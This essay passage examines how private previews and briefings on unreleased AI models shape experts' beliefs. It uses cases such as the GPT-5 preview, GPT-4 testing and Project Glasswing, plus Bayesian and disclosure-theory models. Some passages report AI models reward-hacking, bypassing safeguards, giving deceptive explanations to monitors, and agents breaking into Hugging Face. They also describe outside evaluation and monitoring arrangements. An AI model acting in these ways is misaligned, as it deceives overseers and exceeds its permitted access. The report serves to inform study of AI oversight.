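# Private briefings on unreleased AI systems: how they change experts' beliefs, and the ethics of such access

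## How outsiders are shown unreleased AI systems

Private access means that an AI developer lets chosen outsiders see a system, or evidence about a system, that is not public. These developers are mainly the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The outsiders include scientists, legislators, professional testers and writers, many of whom promise to keep some or all of what they see confidential. When they later speak publicly about what AI can do, their audience cannot inspect the evidence behind their judgement. People therefore disagree about whether private access makes experts more accurate or only more confident, and about what the companies and these outsiders owe everyone else.

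In an ordinary case from the summer of 2025, OpenAI invited five software developers to its headquarters for a "preview event" shortly before it released GPT-5. They were Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak, Shawn "swyx" Wang and Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework who also blogs about AI. Willison (2025) described the terms on launch day, 7 August. He had to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) and a waiver that let OpenAI use video of him. He suspected that the event concerned either GPT-5 or models that OpenAI planned to let anyone download. OpenAI gave all five early access to the new models and asked them to experiment for a couple of hours while a professional camera crew filmed. It paid Willison for his time, and the film was on YouTube by launch day.

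Willison says in *About me* that OpenAI asked for no say over what he wrote afterwards, except that he keep to the agreed release date. He adds that he has otherwise taken no money from companies that sell language models. On launch day, after two weeks with GPT-5, Willison (2025) called it his new favourite model, but "not a dramatic departure" from earlier ones. The case involves most of what people argue about in private access, including secrecy, money, publicity and a real chance to test the model, but in a mild form and with nothing scandalous.

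### Five forms of access

The five developers could type what they liked. Many guests cannot, and how much they learn depends largely on what they control.

| Form | Who chooses the tasks | Who sees the failures | What others can repeat later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | The developer | The developer; the audience sees only what goes wrong in the room | Little, unless the company releases the system and someone noted the exact inputs |
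| Hands-on access | The outsider | The outsider, on the tasks he or she tried | The same tests, if the released system matches the preview |
| Briefing on internal evidence | The developer, before the briefing | The developer; the outsider sees the failures in the records on show | Usually nothing without the same records |
| Finished result sent for comment | The developer | The developer | The check of the result, but not the run that produced it |
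| Work on site | Both, within an agreed scope | The outsider, within that scope | Tests on released models; the rest needs another team with the same access |

In a staged demonstration, the developer picks the tasks and operates the system, so the audience cannot tell how often the same task fails. Public accounts of such sessions give little detail. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026), which relays a report by Punchbowl News, describes a prominent Republican member of the US House of Representatives who came away "scared" from a closed-door demonstration. Readers cannot learn from this second-hand account of one person's reaction what the system did. In April 2026, House members attended a briefing on jailbroken models, which are systems that someone has altered to get round their safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over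 new AI models* (2026) reported that Representative August Pfluger said afterwards that what he saw there "with just a short amount of time typing in questions" was very scary. Even this direct quotation leaves out who chose the questions, so readers cannot tell whether Pfluger ran a small test of his own or watched a staged demonstration.

Hands-on access lets guests test a model on problems its developer did not choose. Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* describes a GPT-5 preview where guests brought their own tests. Browne used a puzzle with a ball and a hexagon, Willison asked for pelicans, and Hylak tested the model's writing. Wang tried a bug in his own codebase that he had failed to fix after dozens of hours with Claude Code, a rival tool. GPT-5 added instrumentation to the code, had him report the logs back to it, and found the solution. OpenAI could hardly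 have prepared for that bug, so the result is stronger evidence than a polished demonstration, although it is only one success on one problem.

The weakness of hands-on access is that the system may change before anyone else can try it. Browne loved the preview model but changed his view after the release. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, he said the GPT-5 on sale was not the one he had tested. If he was right, nobody outside the company could rerun his tests on the same model. Professional testers face a similar problem, and one remedy is to let them test several versions. OpenAI wrote in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates.

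In a briefing on internal evidence, the outsider looks at test results, logs or incident records that the company already holds. The company has already run the tests, so the outsider controls only which questions to ask. Such a briefing can be an hour of talk. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models and what these meant for cybersecurity. Anthropic was then withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public for fear of the damage it could do. A briefing can also be a long exercise with documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, based its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies also let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working text that a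 model produces before it answers. The more serious arrangements often combine a briefing with hands-on access in this way.

A company can protect its secrets most easily by sharing only a finished result. If it believes its model has proved a theorem, it can send the proof to a mathematician, who can check every line without using the model but cannot check how many attempts failed or how much help the model had. A risk assessment is harder to judge from a document alone, and reviewers tend to ask for more information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines one part of an Anthropic report, which discusses the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. Besides the public text, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from it, a draft of the company's own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR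 tried to mark every place where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so that readers can see which parts they have to take on trust.

Outsiders have the most room to investigate when they work on site, because someone who stays for weeks can follow one finding to the next. Such people are usually called embedded evaluators. One argument for embedding them is that outsiders need earlier access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers, argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the incident in the summer of 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.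 Testing the model alone also cannot reveal risks in a company's own procedures, such as monitoring that does not cover every use of a model.

Outsiders who work on site have quite different degrees of freedom. In October 2026 Anthropic began to give six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, reports that they received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them some of the resources that its own researchers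 use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like" access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access it received is not comparable to that. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts. It may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that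 none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

### Who gets invited, and what each side gains

Outside evaluators get access that they could not buy, and sometimes little other compensation. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it model access and tokens, the units of text by which they meter use. Transluce also takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. The companies get a second opinion. OpenAI writes that outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation" and help it decide whether to release a system. Assessors also help a company keep political promises. OpenAI tied its embedded assessments to the White House Accord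 on Super Intelligence, a September 2026 agreement in which leading AI companies committed to independent assessment.

Private briefings give legislators and officials early warning of what they may have to regulate. In July 2026, Altman planned to brief the Trump administration and members of Congress on OpenAI's next generation of models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). His closed-door meetings on Capitol Hill fell days before a deadline for federal agencies to produce a framework for evaluating advanced AI, according to Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. The meetings let lawmakers hear about future systems from someone who knew them well, and let Altman speak to lawmakers while the government was writing rules for his company.

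Writers and independent developers gain time and an audience. Lenny's Newsletter promoted a podcast episode on GPT-5 by introducing its host as one of the first users outside OpenAI. The company gets publicity from people other developers trust. Money is often the smaller part of the exchange, and the terms vary a good deal even for one person. Willison reports that Microsoft paid for his flight, hotel and some dinners, but not for his time, when he previewed a coding tool, and that Nvidia lent him hardware with a publication date as the only condition.

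Scientists see results in their own field early, and the company gets a judgement that its own staff could not credibly provide. A company may also show a system to someone it hopes to recruit as an adviser or public ally, in which case the demonstration is partly a job offer.

### Promises of silence

Three legal devices keep outsiders from making public what they see. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the signer to reveal specified information, for a time or indefinitely. An embargo is an agreement to stay silent until a set date or event, usually a product launch. Under government classification, officials use the state's authority rather than a contract to restrict information to people with clearance and a need to know it, and disclosing it may be a crime. More than one of these can apply to the same event, as when Willison was under both an NDA and an embargo.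 The House committee staff heard from OpenAI and Anthropic in classified sessions.

### How far a showing should move a belief

Whether an outsider has learned something or merely been impressed is partly a question of arithmetic. A prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, joins the two. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

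posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a claim H and evidence E, P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), and the same formula holds for "not H". Dividing the formula for H by the formula for "not H" cancels P(E) and leaves the line above.

Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 20% chance that an unreleased model can solve research problems of a certain kind. She brings an unpublished problem of her own and the model solves it. She judges that this would happen 60% of the time if the model had this general ability and 5% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12, so her odds go from 1:4 to 12:4, which is a probability of 75%. If the company had picked the problem, the model would have been more likely to solve it even without the general ability, so the ratio would be closer to 1 and the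 success should raise her confidence less.

An expert's conclusion depends on their prior as much as on the evidence, so two people can watch the same session, reason correctly and still disagree. A colleague who began at 1% and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 12 should end at about 11%.

A member of the public who hears only that the expert left convinced has just the expert's verdict as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often experts leave such sessions convinced when the claim is true, compared with when it is false. If nine in ten would be convinced by a true claim and six in ten by a false one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a listener who initially thought the claim 20% likely to be true should raise that only to about 27%.

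### Three positions

People who consider private access informative argue that publishing some of the best evidence would help malicious actors or expose trade secrets, so chosen outsiders should study it and report their conclusions. Anthropic gives this reasoning in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Sceptics say private access persuades more than it informs, because the company selects what its guests see and because taking part in a launch strengthens any liking a guest already has, as Birchtree observed of the GPT-5 preview. Others would accept private access only on published terms, so that everyone can see who chose the evidence, who paid and who could cut the report. Transluce similarly set out its conditions before its staff began work at OpenAI.

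## The case that private access informs experts

Supporters of private access point out that a company usually has a model for weeks or months before the public can use it, so an expert who studies only released systems is judging older technology. Private access can correct that, especially when a sceptic chooses the tests. Supporters also argue that governments and the people who defend computer networks need warning before a dangerous capability spreads.

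### The gap between internal and public models

Researchers at Microsoft, which had invested more than a billion dollars in OpenAI, first saw GPT-4 in September 2022, six months before its release. Several of them describe that period in *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the public radio show This American Life. In that time OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and many people formed their first opinion of language models from a weaker system than the one Microsoft was testing in secret.

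An expert who can test only public AI models may underestimate what AI can already do, even if those models are just a few months old. In March 2026 Anthropic's security researchers wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was far better at finding and fixing flaws in software than at exploiting them. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public. In an experiment using flaws in the Firefox web browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a computer, only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment. Opus 4.6 was only two months old at the time, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. An expert who tested it thoroughly in early April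 would have concluded that it could barely write exploits. If Anthropic's figures are right, the company already had a model that was much better at writing them.

Experts can try to allow for the delay by extrapolating from past progress, but their guesses may be far off. Sébastien Bubeck, who led a machine-learning group at Microsoft Research, gives a personal example in *The Physics of AI with Sébastien Bubeck* (Microsoft Research, 2023). As a doctoral student, he expected a machine to beat people at the board game Go by the end of the 2010s, and to handle language perhaps twenty years after that. By his account, both happened within the decade.

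Companies also change a model before they release it. Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as a red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its faults. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he recalls that the early version would answer when testers asked how to kill as many people as possible. Developers train models to refuse such requests, so someone who tests only the public version may wrongly conclude that the model is unable to answer them.

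The most recent evidence of a gap comes from people close to the companies. On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that more than two dozen sources saw AI's power outpacing human control at a dangerous rate. According to a Brazilian account of the report, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the sources said that the two companies' next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but have proved harder to control in internal tests.

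Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that two problems worried them most. The first is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. A capable model can learn to get the reward by cheating, and may bypass its safeguards to do so. The second is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and the most advanced internal ones reportedly give deceptive explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, even outsiders allowed to read a model's chain of thought, as METR's staff were, could be misinformed.

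These claims come from unnamed sources whom Mills (2026) describes in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* as familiar with internal debates at the two companies. Readers cannot tell what each source saw or whether their colleagues would agree. Some Anthropic researchers have voiced similar fears under their own names. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, said that senior people at AI companies express fear in private but use milder words with the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

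Outsiders have been able to check at least one product of an unreleased model. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, produced with the help of a research version of Claude. The communities around Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, say they have verified it. Exame cautions that this confirms one piece of mathematics and does not show whether the model is safe. The Axios report's claims about capability therefore have some public support, while its claims about control depend much more on testimony.

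The sources also disagree about what to do. Some think the control problem is technical and researchers can fix it, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Business Today's *Stop training new models* mentions that insiders have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use, or offering them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it had delayed one stage of training to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, though it had released two GPT-6.2 models the week before. The people with the most access to the systems evidently still disagree about policy. When one of them calls for a halt, listeners have reason to give weight to that person's description of the models, but the recommendation also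 depends on values and on guesses about the future, where access helps less.

### Sceptics who chose their own tests

In mid-2022, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American high school students. The model had to answer questions it had not been specifically trained on. Gates had met regularly with OpenAI's team since 2016 and admired its progress. He chose biology because he thought the exam required critical thinking as well as recall. He writes in *The Age of AI has Begun* that he expected the challenge to take OpenAI two or three years.

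OpenAI came back in September. Gates watched its staff give the model 60 multiple-choice questions, of which it got 59 right, and six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the exam a 5, the highest score. The people in the room also asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its answer was probably better than most of them could have given. He concluded that he had seen the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface. A demonstration of that interface in 1980 had shaped Microsoft's plans for the next 15 years.

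Gates chose the exam and an outsider marked it, so this was more than a staged demonstration. But OpenAI's staff operated the model and had months to prepare, and Gates does not explain how anyone checked that the questions were absent from its training data. He was also not much of a sceptic. Prakash (2023), in *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'*, calls him famously optimistic about AI. The best evidence that the session informed him is that his forecast had been wrong by years. The session did not change his mind about everything. He noted in his essay that models invented hotels and got mathematics wrong, and he held that the recent breakthroughs had not brought machines with their own goals substantially closer.

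Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, came to a similar demonstration with more doubts, and was a little worried that Microsoft was putting so much money into the technology. GPT-4 answered a biology question correctly and explained why, repeatedly using the word "because". Lee still thought that a machine built on correlations could not understand cause and effect. His colleague Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, believed that language models bluffed. He compared them to his wife, a psychologist who can talk her way through any subject for a couple of minutes and once convinced a mathematics professor that she was a mathematician.

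Soon afterwards Microsoft gave a limited number of its people access to GPT-4 under an NDA. They could now type in whatever they liked, but first they had to find questions that the model could not answer from memory. Standard benchmarks were of little use because nobody in the group knew exactly what data OpenAI had trained it on. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench tests so researchers could tell whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck and his colleagues therefore made up their own tasks.

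They asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The older ChatGPT had suggested balancing a nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and then adding the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail. One night Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, an obscure programming language for diagrams, and it produced a crude but recognisable animal with a horn.

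Ece Kamar, another of the researchers, assumed that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn from the internet. To test this, the group took the code for the drawing, removed the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. They then asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn to the altered code, and it placed one on the head. A memorised picture would have helped little with this task. The result was strong evidence because Kamar had proposed a rival explanation and the group had run a test on which the two explanations predicted different outcomes.

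Lee's favourite test was weaker in this respect. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves, and then both come back. The task is to say where each of them thinks the cat is. GPT-4 answered correctly for both men, and added that the cat thinks it is in the box and that the box and the basket think nothing. But this kind of puzzle is well known, and the model's training data may have included many versions of it.

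This American Life reports that all 14 researchers had come to similar conclusions by the end. They published them in March 2023 as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence means software that could learn any task or subject. Eldan said that he had run out of arguments for his old view and that the model was, by his standards, an intellectual being. Bubeck thought it really understood what a unicorn was, but Lee would still not say that it truly understands.

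The group also found failures of the kind that a company has good reason to leave out of a demonstration. GPT-4 played noughts and crosses very badly and made basic mistakes in arithmetic. Bubeck liked to give it a short sum and ask which single digit to change to alter the result in a particular way. The model could not try out the possibilities before answering, so it produced a wrong answer and then a justification for it.

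Bayes' rule explains why supporters value this kind of witness. Suppose sceptics with hands-on access are convinced six times in ten when a claim is true and only once in ten when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so a listener who gave the claim a 20% chance should raise that to 60% after hearing that a sceptic was convinced. In the earlier example, where false claims convinced six guests in ten, the same listener's estimate rose only to about 27%.

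The fourteen researchers who changed their minds about GPT-4 did not form their views independently, however. They could not discuss it with anyone who lacked access, so a small group of them met every Friday to share their latest experiences. They also all worked for a company with a large stake in OpenAI. There is no agreed test of intelligence, and several outside researchers who read the paper told This American Life that proving GPT-4 was intelligent would take many experiments that nobody had yet done. The private tests are much better evidence that GPT-4 could handle tasks it had not memorised than that it was intelligent.

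### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Anyone could ask GPT-4 to draw a unicorn once OpenAI had released it, but supporters of private access say that some evidence has to stay secret for longer because it is an information hazard, meaning true information that would create a risk if it spread. Their main example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that Mythos Preview can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to chosen organisations that could use the model to repair their software, instead of releasing it to everyone.

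Part of the hazard was that attackers could have exploited the flaws if a list had been made public. Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. They described a few that the maintainers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The model was also a hazard. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a way of running their own code on someone else's machine, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine separate steps into an end-to-end attack. Letting everyone repeat the experiment, the usual scientific remedy for doubt, is unusually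 risky here because anyone who could check the claim could also carry out the attack.

Carlini and colleagues concede that secrecy makes some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its secret reports on software flaws. A hash is a short string that anyone who has a document can compute from it, but that does not reveal what the document contains. Anthropic promised to release each report once the disclosure process was over, at most 135 days after telling the software's owner about the flaw. Readers can then compute the hash themselves, and if it matches, Anthropic must have had that exact report when it published the hash. Readers still need someone to judge whether the flaw was as serious as the company claimed.

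Information hazards are a good reason to withhold an unpatched flaw or a model that writes exploits overnight, but a poor reason to withhold the number of failed attempts, the cost of a search or the design of a test. Anthropic published a fair amount of the second kind of information, including a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. Carlini and colleagues also disclosed that finding the OpenBSD bug took about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total.

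### Lead time for defenders and governments

Secrecy of this kind helps only if someone uses the time it provides. Some of Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced the project. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

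Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to favour defenders in the long run, as fuzzers did. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks it, helped attackers, as people had feared, but are now a standard part of defence. The danger lies in the transition, because a model can find flaws faster than people can confirm and repair them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, a defender who waited for a public release would start repairs just as attackers started looking for targets.

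Governments used the time as well. Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of AI since 2023, ran its own tests and reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). Katherine Forrest, a former judge, writes in *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (2026) that news of the model led the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve to call an emergency meeting with the heads of large banks. She was convinced by what Anthropic had published, so a public warning can also prompt people to act, but it could not have let a bank or a software company search its own code for the flaws.

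That search also lets the partners learn about flaws without having to trust Anthropic. A company that runs Mythos Preview on its own software can reproduce each flaw and see whether the program fails. Each partner could also settle how well Anthropic's wider claims held up for the code it owned, though not how well they held up in general.

### Guests chosen by the company

One objection is that the companies choose whom to admit and may prefer people who are likely to agree with them. The researchers who tested GPT-4 worked for one of OpenAI's investors. The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, described the recipients of Mythos Preview as "handpicked companies chosen largely from Big Tech". Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and they have a commercial interest in the model's reputation because they offer it to Glasswing participants through their cloud services.

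Supporters reply that somebody has to decide who gets access while open access is dangerous, and that Anthropic chose organisations according to how much damage an attack on them would do. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October it opened three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. Some of the organisations with access also have reasons to be critical. Google builds competing models and gains little by exaggerating what Anthropic's can do, and the AI Security Institute answers to the British government.

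This reply is good on whether the flaws are real, since a bug in a company's own code exists regardless of who chose the experts. It is less convincing on broader questions, such as how dangerous a model is overall or whether anyone should release it, because different experts might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic chose people with a great deal to protect, who may well be quicker than others to believe in a threat. Most of the objection would disappear if an independent body chose the experts. Anthropic has suggested that such a body might eventually take over the cybersecurity work, but for now Anthropic decides who gets access.

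## The case that private access is a tool of persuasion

Critics of private access object mainly to companies choosing which evidence experts see, and less to companies choosing which experts to invite. A company can do much to convince an audience that its model is powerful, or safe, without making a false statement, by picking which results to show. This is called selective disclosure, in which someone with an interest in the conclusion chooses to show only part of the evidence.

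### The best of ten attempts

Suppose a senator's adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that an unreleased system is strong at a certain kind of task. A strong system would succeed on 80% of attempts and a weak one on 20%. The presenter runs the task once in front of her, and the system succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so her odds should go from 1:4 to 1:1, a 50% chance.

Now suppose that the presenter ran the task ten times the night before and plays her a recording of the best attempt. She will see a success unless all ten attempts failed. For a strong system the chance of that is 0.2^10, about one in ten million, and for a weak system it is 0.8^10, about 11%. The likelihood ratio is therefore

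(1 − 0.2^10) / (1 − 0.8^10) ≈ 1.12

and her belief should rise from 20% to only about 22%. The recording may look exactly like the live success. If she does not know about the other nine attempts she will go to 50% anyway, and she would do so for 89% of weak systems, because that is how often a weak system succeeds at least once in ten tries.

Most of the damage comes from the first few extra attempts.

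| Attempts the presenter can choose from | Chance that a weak system supplies a success | Likelihood ratio of the success shown | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.67 | 40% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.03 | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.49 | 27% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 22% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.01 | 20% |

The full record of the ten attempts could have taught her a great deal. Each success would multiply her odds that the system was strong by 4, and each failure would divide them by 4. Eight successes and two failures would therefore multiply her odds by 4^6, or 4,096, and leave her almost certain that the system was strong. Two successes and eight failures would leave her almost certain that it was weak, but the presenter could play the same recording in both cases.

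In practice a guest often does not know whether the presenter selected the result. If she thinks it equally likely that she saw a first attempt or the best of ten, she should expect a success 90% of the time from a strong system and about 55% of the time from a weak one. Seeing a success should therefore raise her belief that the system is strong to about 29%.

Selecting the best attempt weakens the evidence much less when a weak system almost never succeeds. Suppose a strong system solves a very hard problem on 30% of attempts and a weak one on 0.1%. Showing only the best of ten attempts cuts the likelihood ratio from 300 to about 98, which is still enough to raise a guest's belief that the system is strong from 20% to 96%. A new proof of a famous conjecture is impressive even if the company hides many failures, but a guest can learn very little from a fluent answer to an ordinary question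 unless she knows how many answers the presenter discarded.

### Selection that the audience knows about

Selected evidence can even be more informative than random evidence if the audience knows how the presenter selected it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees a random sample of results with one who sees the same number of results, but chosen as the highest from a larger batch. In the simplest version, she sees one score, which is the true quality plus random noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), she learns more from the highest score in the batch than from a random one. If it follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, she learns less.

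Picking the highest score raises the result, but an evaluator who knows the size of the batch can allow for that. How much the evaluator learns then depends on how much the highest score varies by luck. Under a bell curve, very high values are so rare that the best score in a large batch is nearly the same each time, and as the batch grows without limit, the evaluator learns the true quality exactly. With a long upper tail, the best score is more likely to be a fluke.

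A demonstration that can only succeed or fail loses this advantage, because a weak system's best attempt looks the same as a strong one's. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator knows about the selection and reasons correctly about it. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a similar model in the laboratory. Participants playing the researcher selected results much as the theory predicts, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly.

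A guest should ask how many attempts the company made and how it chose the one it showed. Anthropic partly answered this for the OpenBSD bug by disclosing that the search took about a thousand runs. A reader can infer from the number of runs and their cost that a single run rarely finds such a bug, but that repeated runs are cheap enough to be worthwhile for an attacker.

### When silence gives a company away

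An obvious defence is to assume the worst about whatever the company leaves out. Economists showed in the early 1980s that this works very well under the right conditions. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples who cannot lie but may be vague. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the buyers know the seller has counted them. If he says a box contains at least six, the buyers conclude it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number, even if he is the only seller in the market. Economists call this unravelling.

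Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. Write θ for the quality of the product, x for all his data and r(x) for what he reports. He could always disclose everything, so he will hold something back only if the buyer's estimate of quality ends up at least as high as it would have been:

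E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x

Here E[θ | x] means the expected quality given x. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so both sides average to the quality expected before anyone reports anything. If one quantity is never larger than another and their averages are equal, they must be equal in every case, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing information.

Grossman's argument requires claims that buyers can easily check later, such as a number of apples or the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify. Milgrom's argument requires buyers who can tell when the salesman is withholding information. He concedes that this assumption is extreme, since it amounts to letting buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

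Time also limits how much a guest can take in. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the observations, and the salesman shows her the most favourable ones. She assumes that everything he left out is no better than the worst item he showed. A guest who sees five test results at an hour-long briefing could likewise treat the weakest as an upper limit on the results she did not see.

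The rule fails if the audience cannot tell how much evidence the company holds. Milgrom mentioned this problem but left it open. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) took it up while asking why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt their firms' business. In Dye's setting, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, a sender who has evidence can pretend to have none. The audience then cannot tell whether a silent sender is hiding evidence or has none.

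Suppose, for example, that a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and there is a 50% chance that the company has run a test that settles the matter. The company publishes good results and withholds bad ones, so it stays silent if it ran no test (a 50% chance) or if it ran one and the system failed (25%). A rational listener who hears nothing, and doesn't know whether the company ran the test, should put the chance that the system is safe at one in three, which is two-thirds of her original confidence. If she knew that the company had run the test, she would put it at zero.

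This is close to the position of most guests at an AI company. They do not know which tests it has run, how often it ran them or what it left out of the presentation. The company may also have honest reasons for silence, such as trade secrets and unpatched software flaws. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that disclosure costs also stop unravelling, since senders will withhold news that is not good enough to justify the cost. A company with something to hide can cite trade secrets or security to explain its silence.

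Legislators have an additional handicap. A buyer can punish every omission by offering a slightly lower price for each doubt, but a lawmaker usually has only a few options, such as voting for or against a bill. According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), a sender facing a policymaker with only a few choices may be able to withhold some information even though he could prove it. He only needs to persuade her to choose the option he prefers, so he has no reason to reveal how narrowly the evidence favors it.

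### Persuading someone who makes no mistakes

Even if a law forced companies to report every result, selective disclosure could still do harm, because companies could choose which tests to run, as *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) shows. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor can design the investigation however he likes, but he must report the whole outcome honestly.

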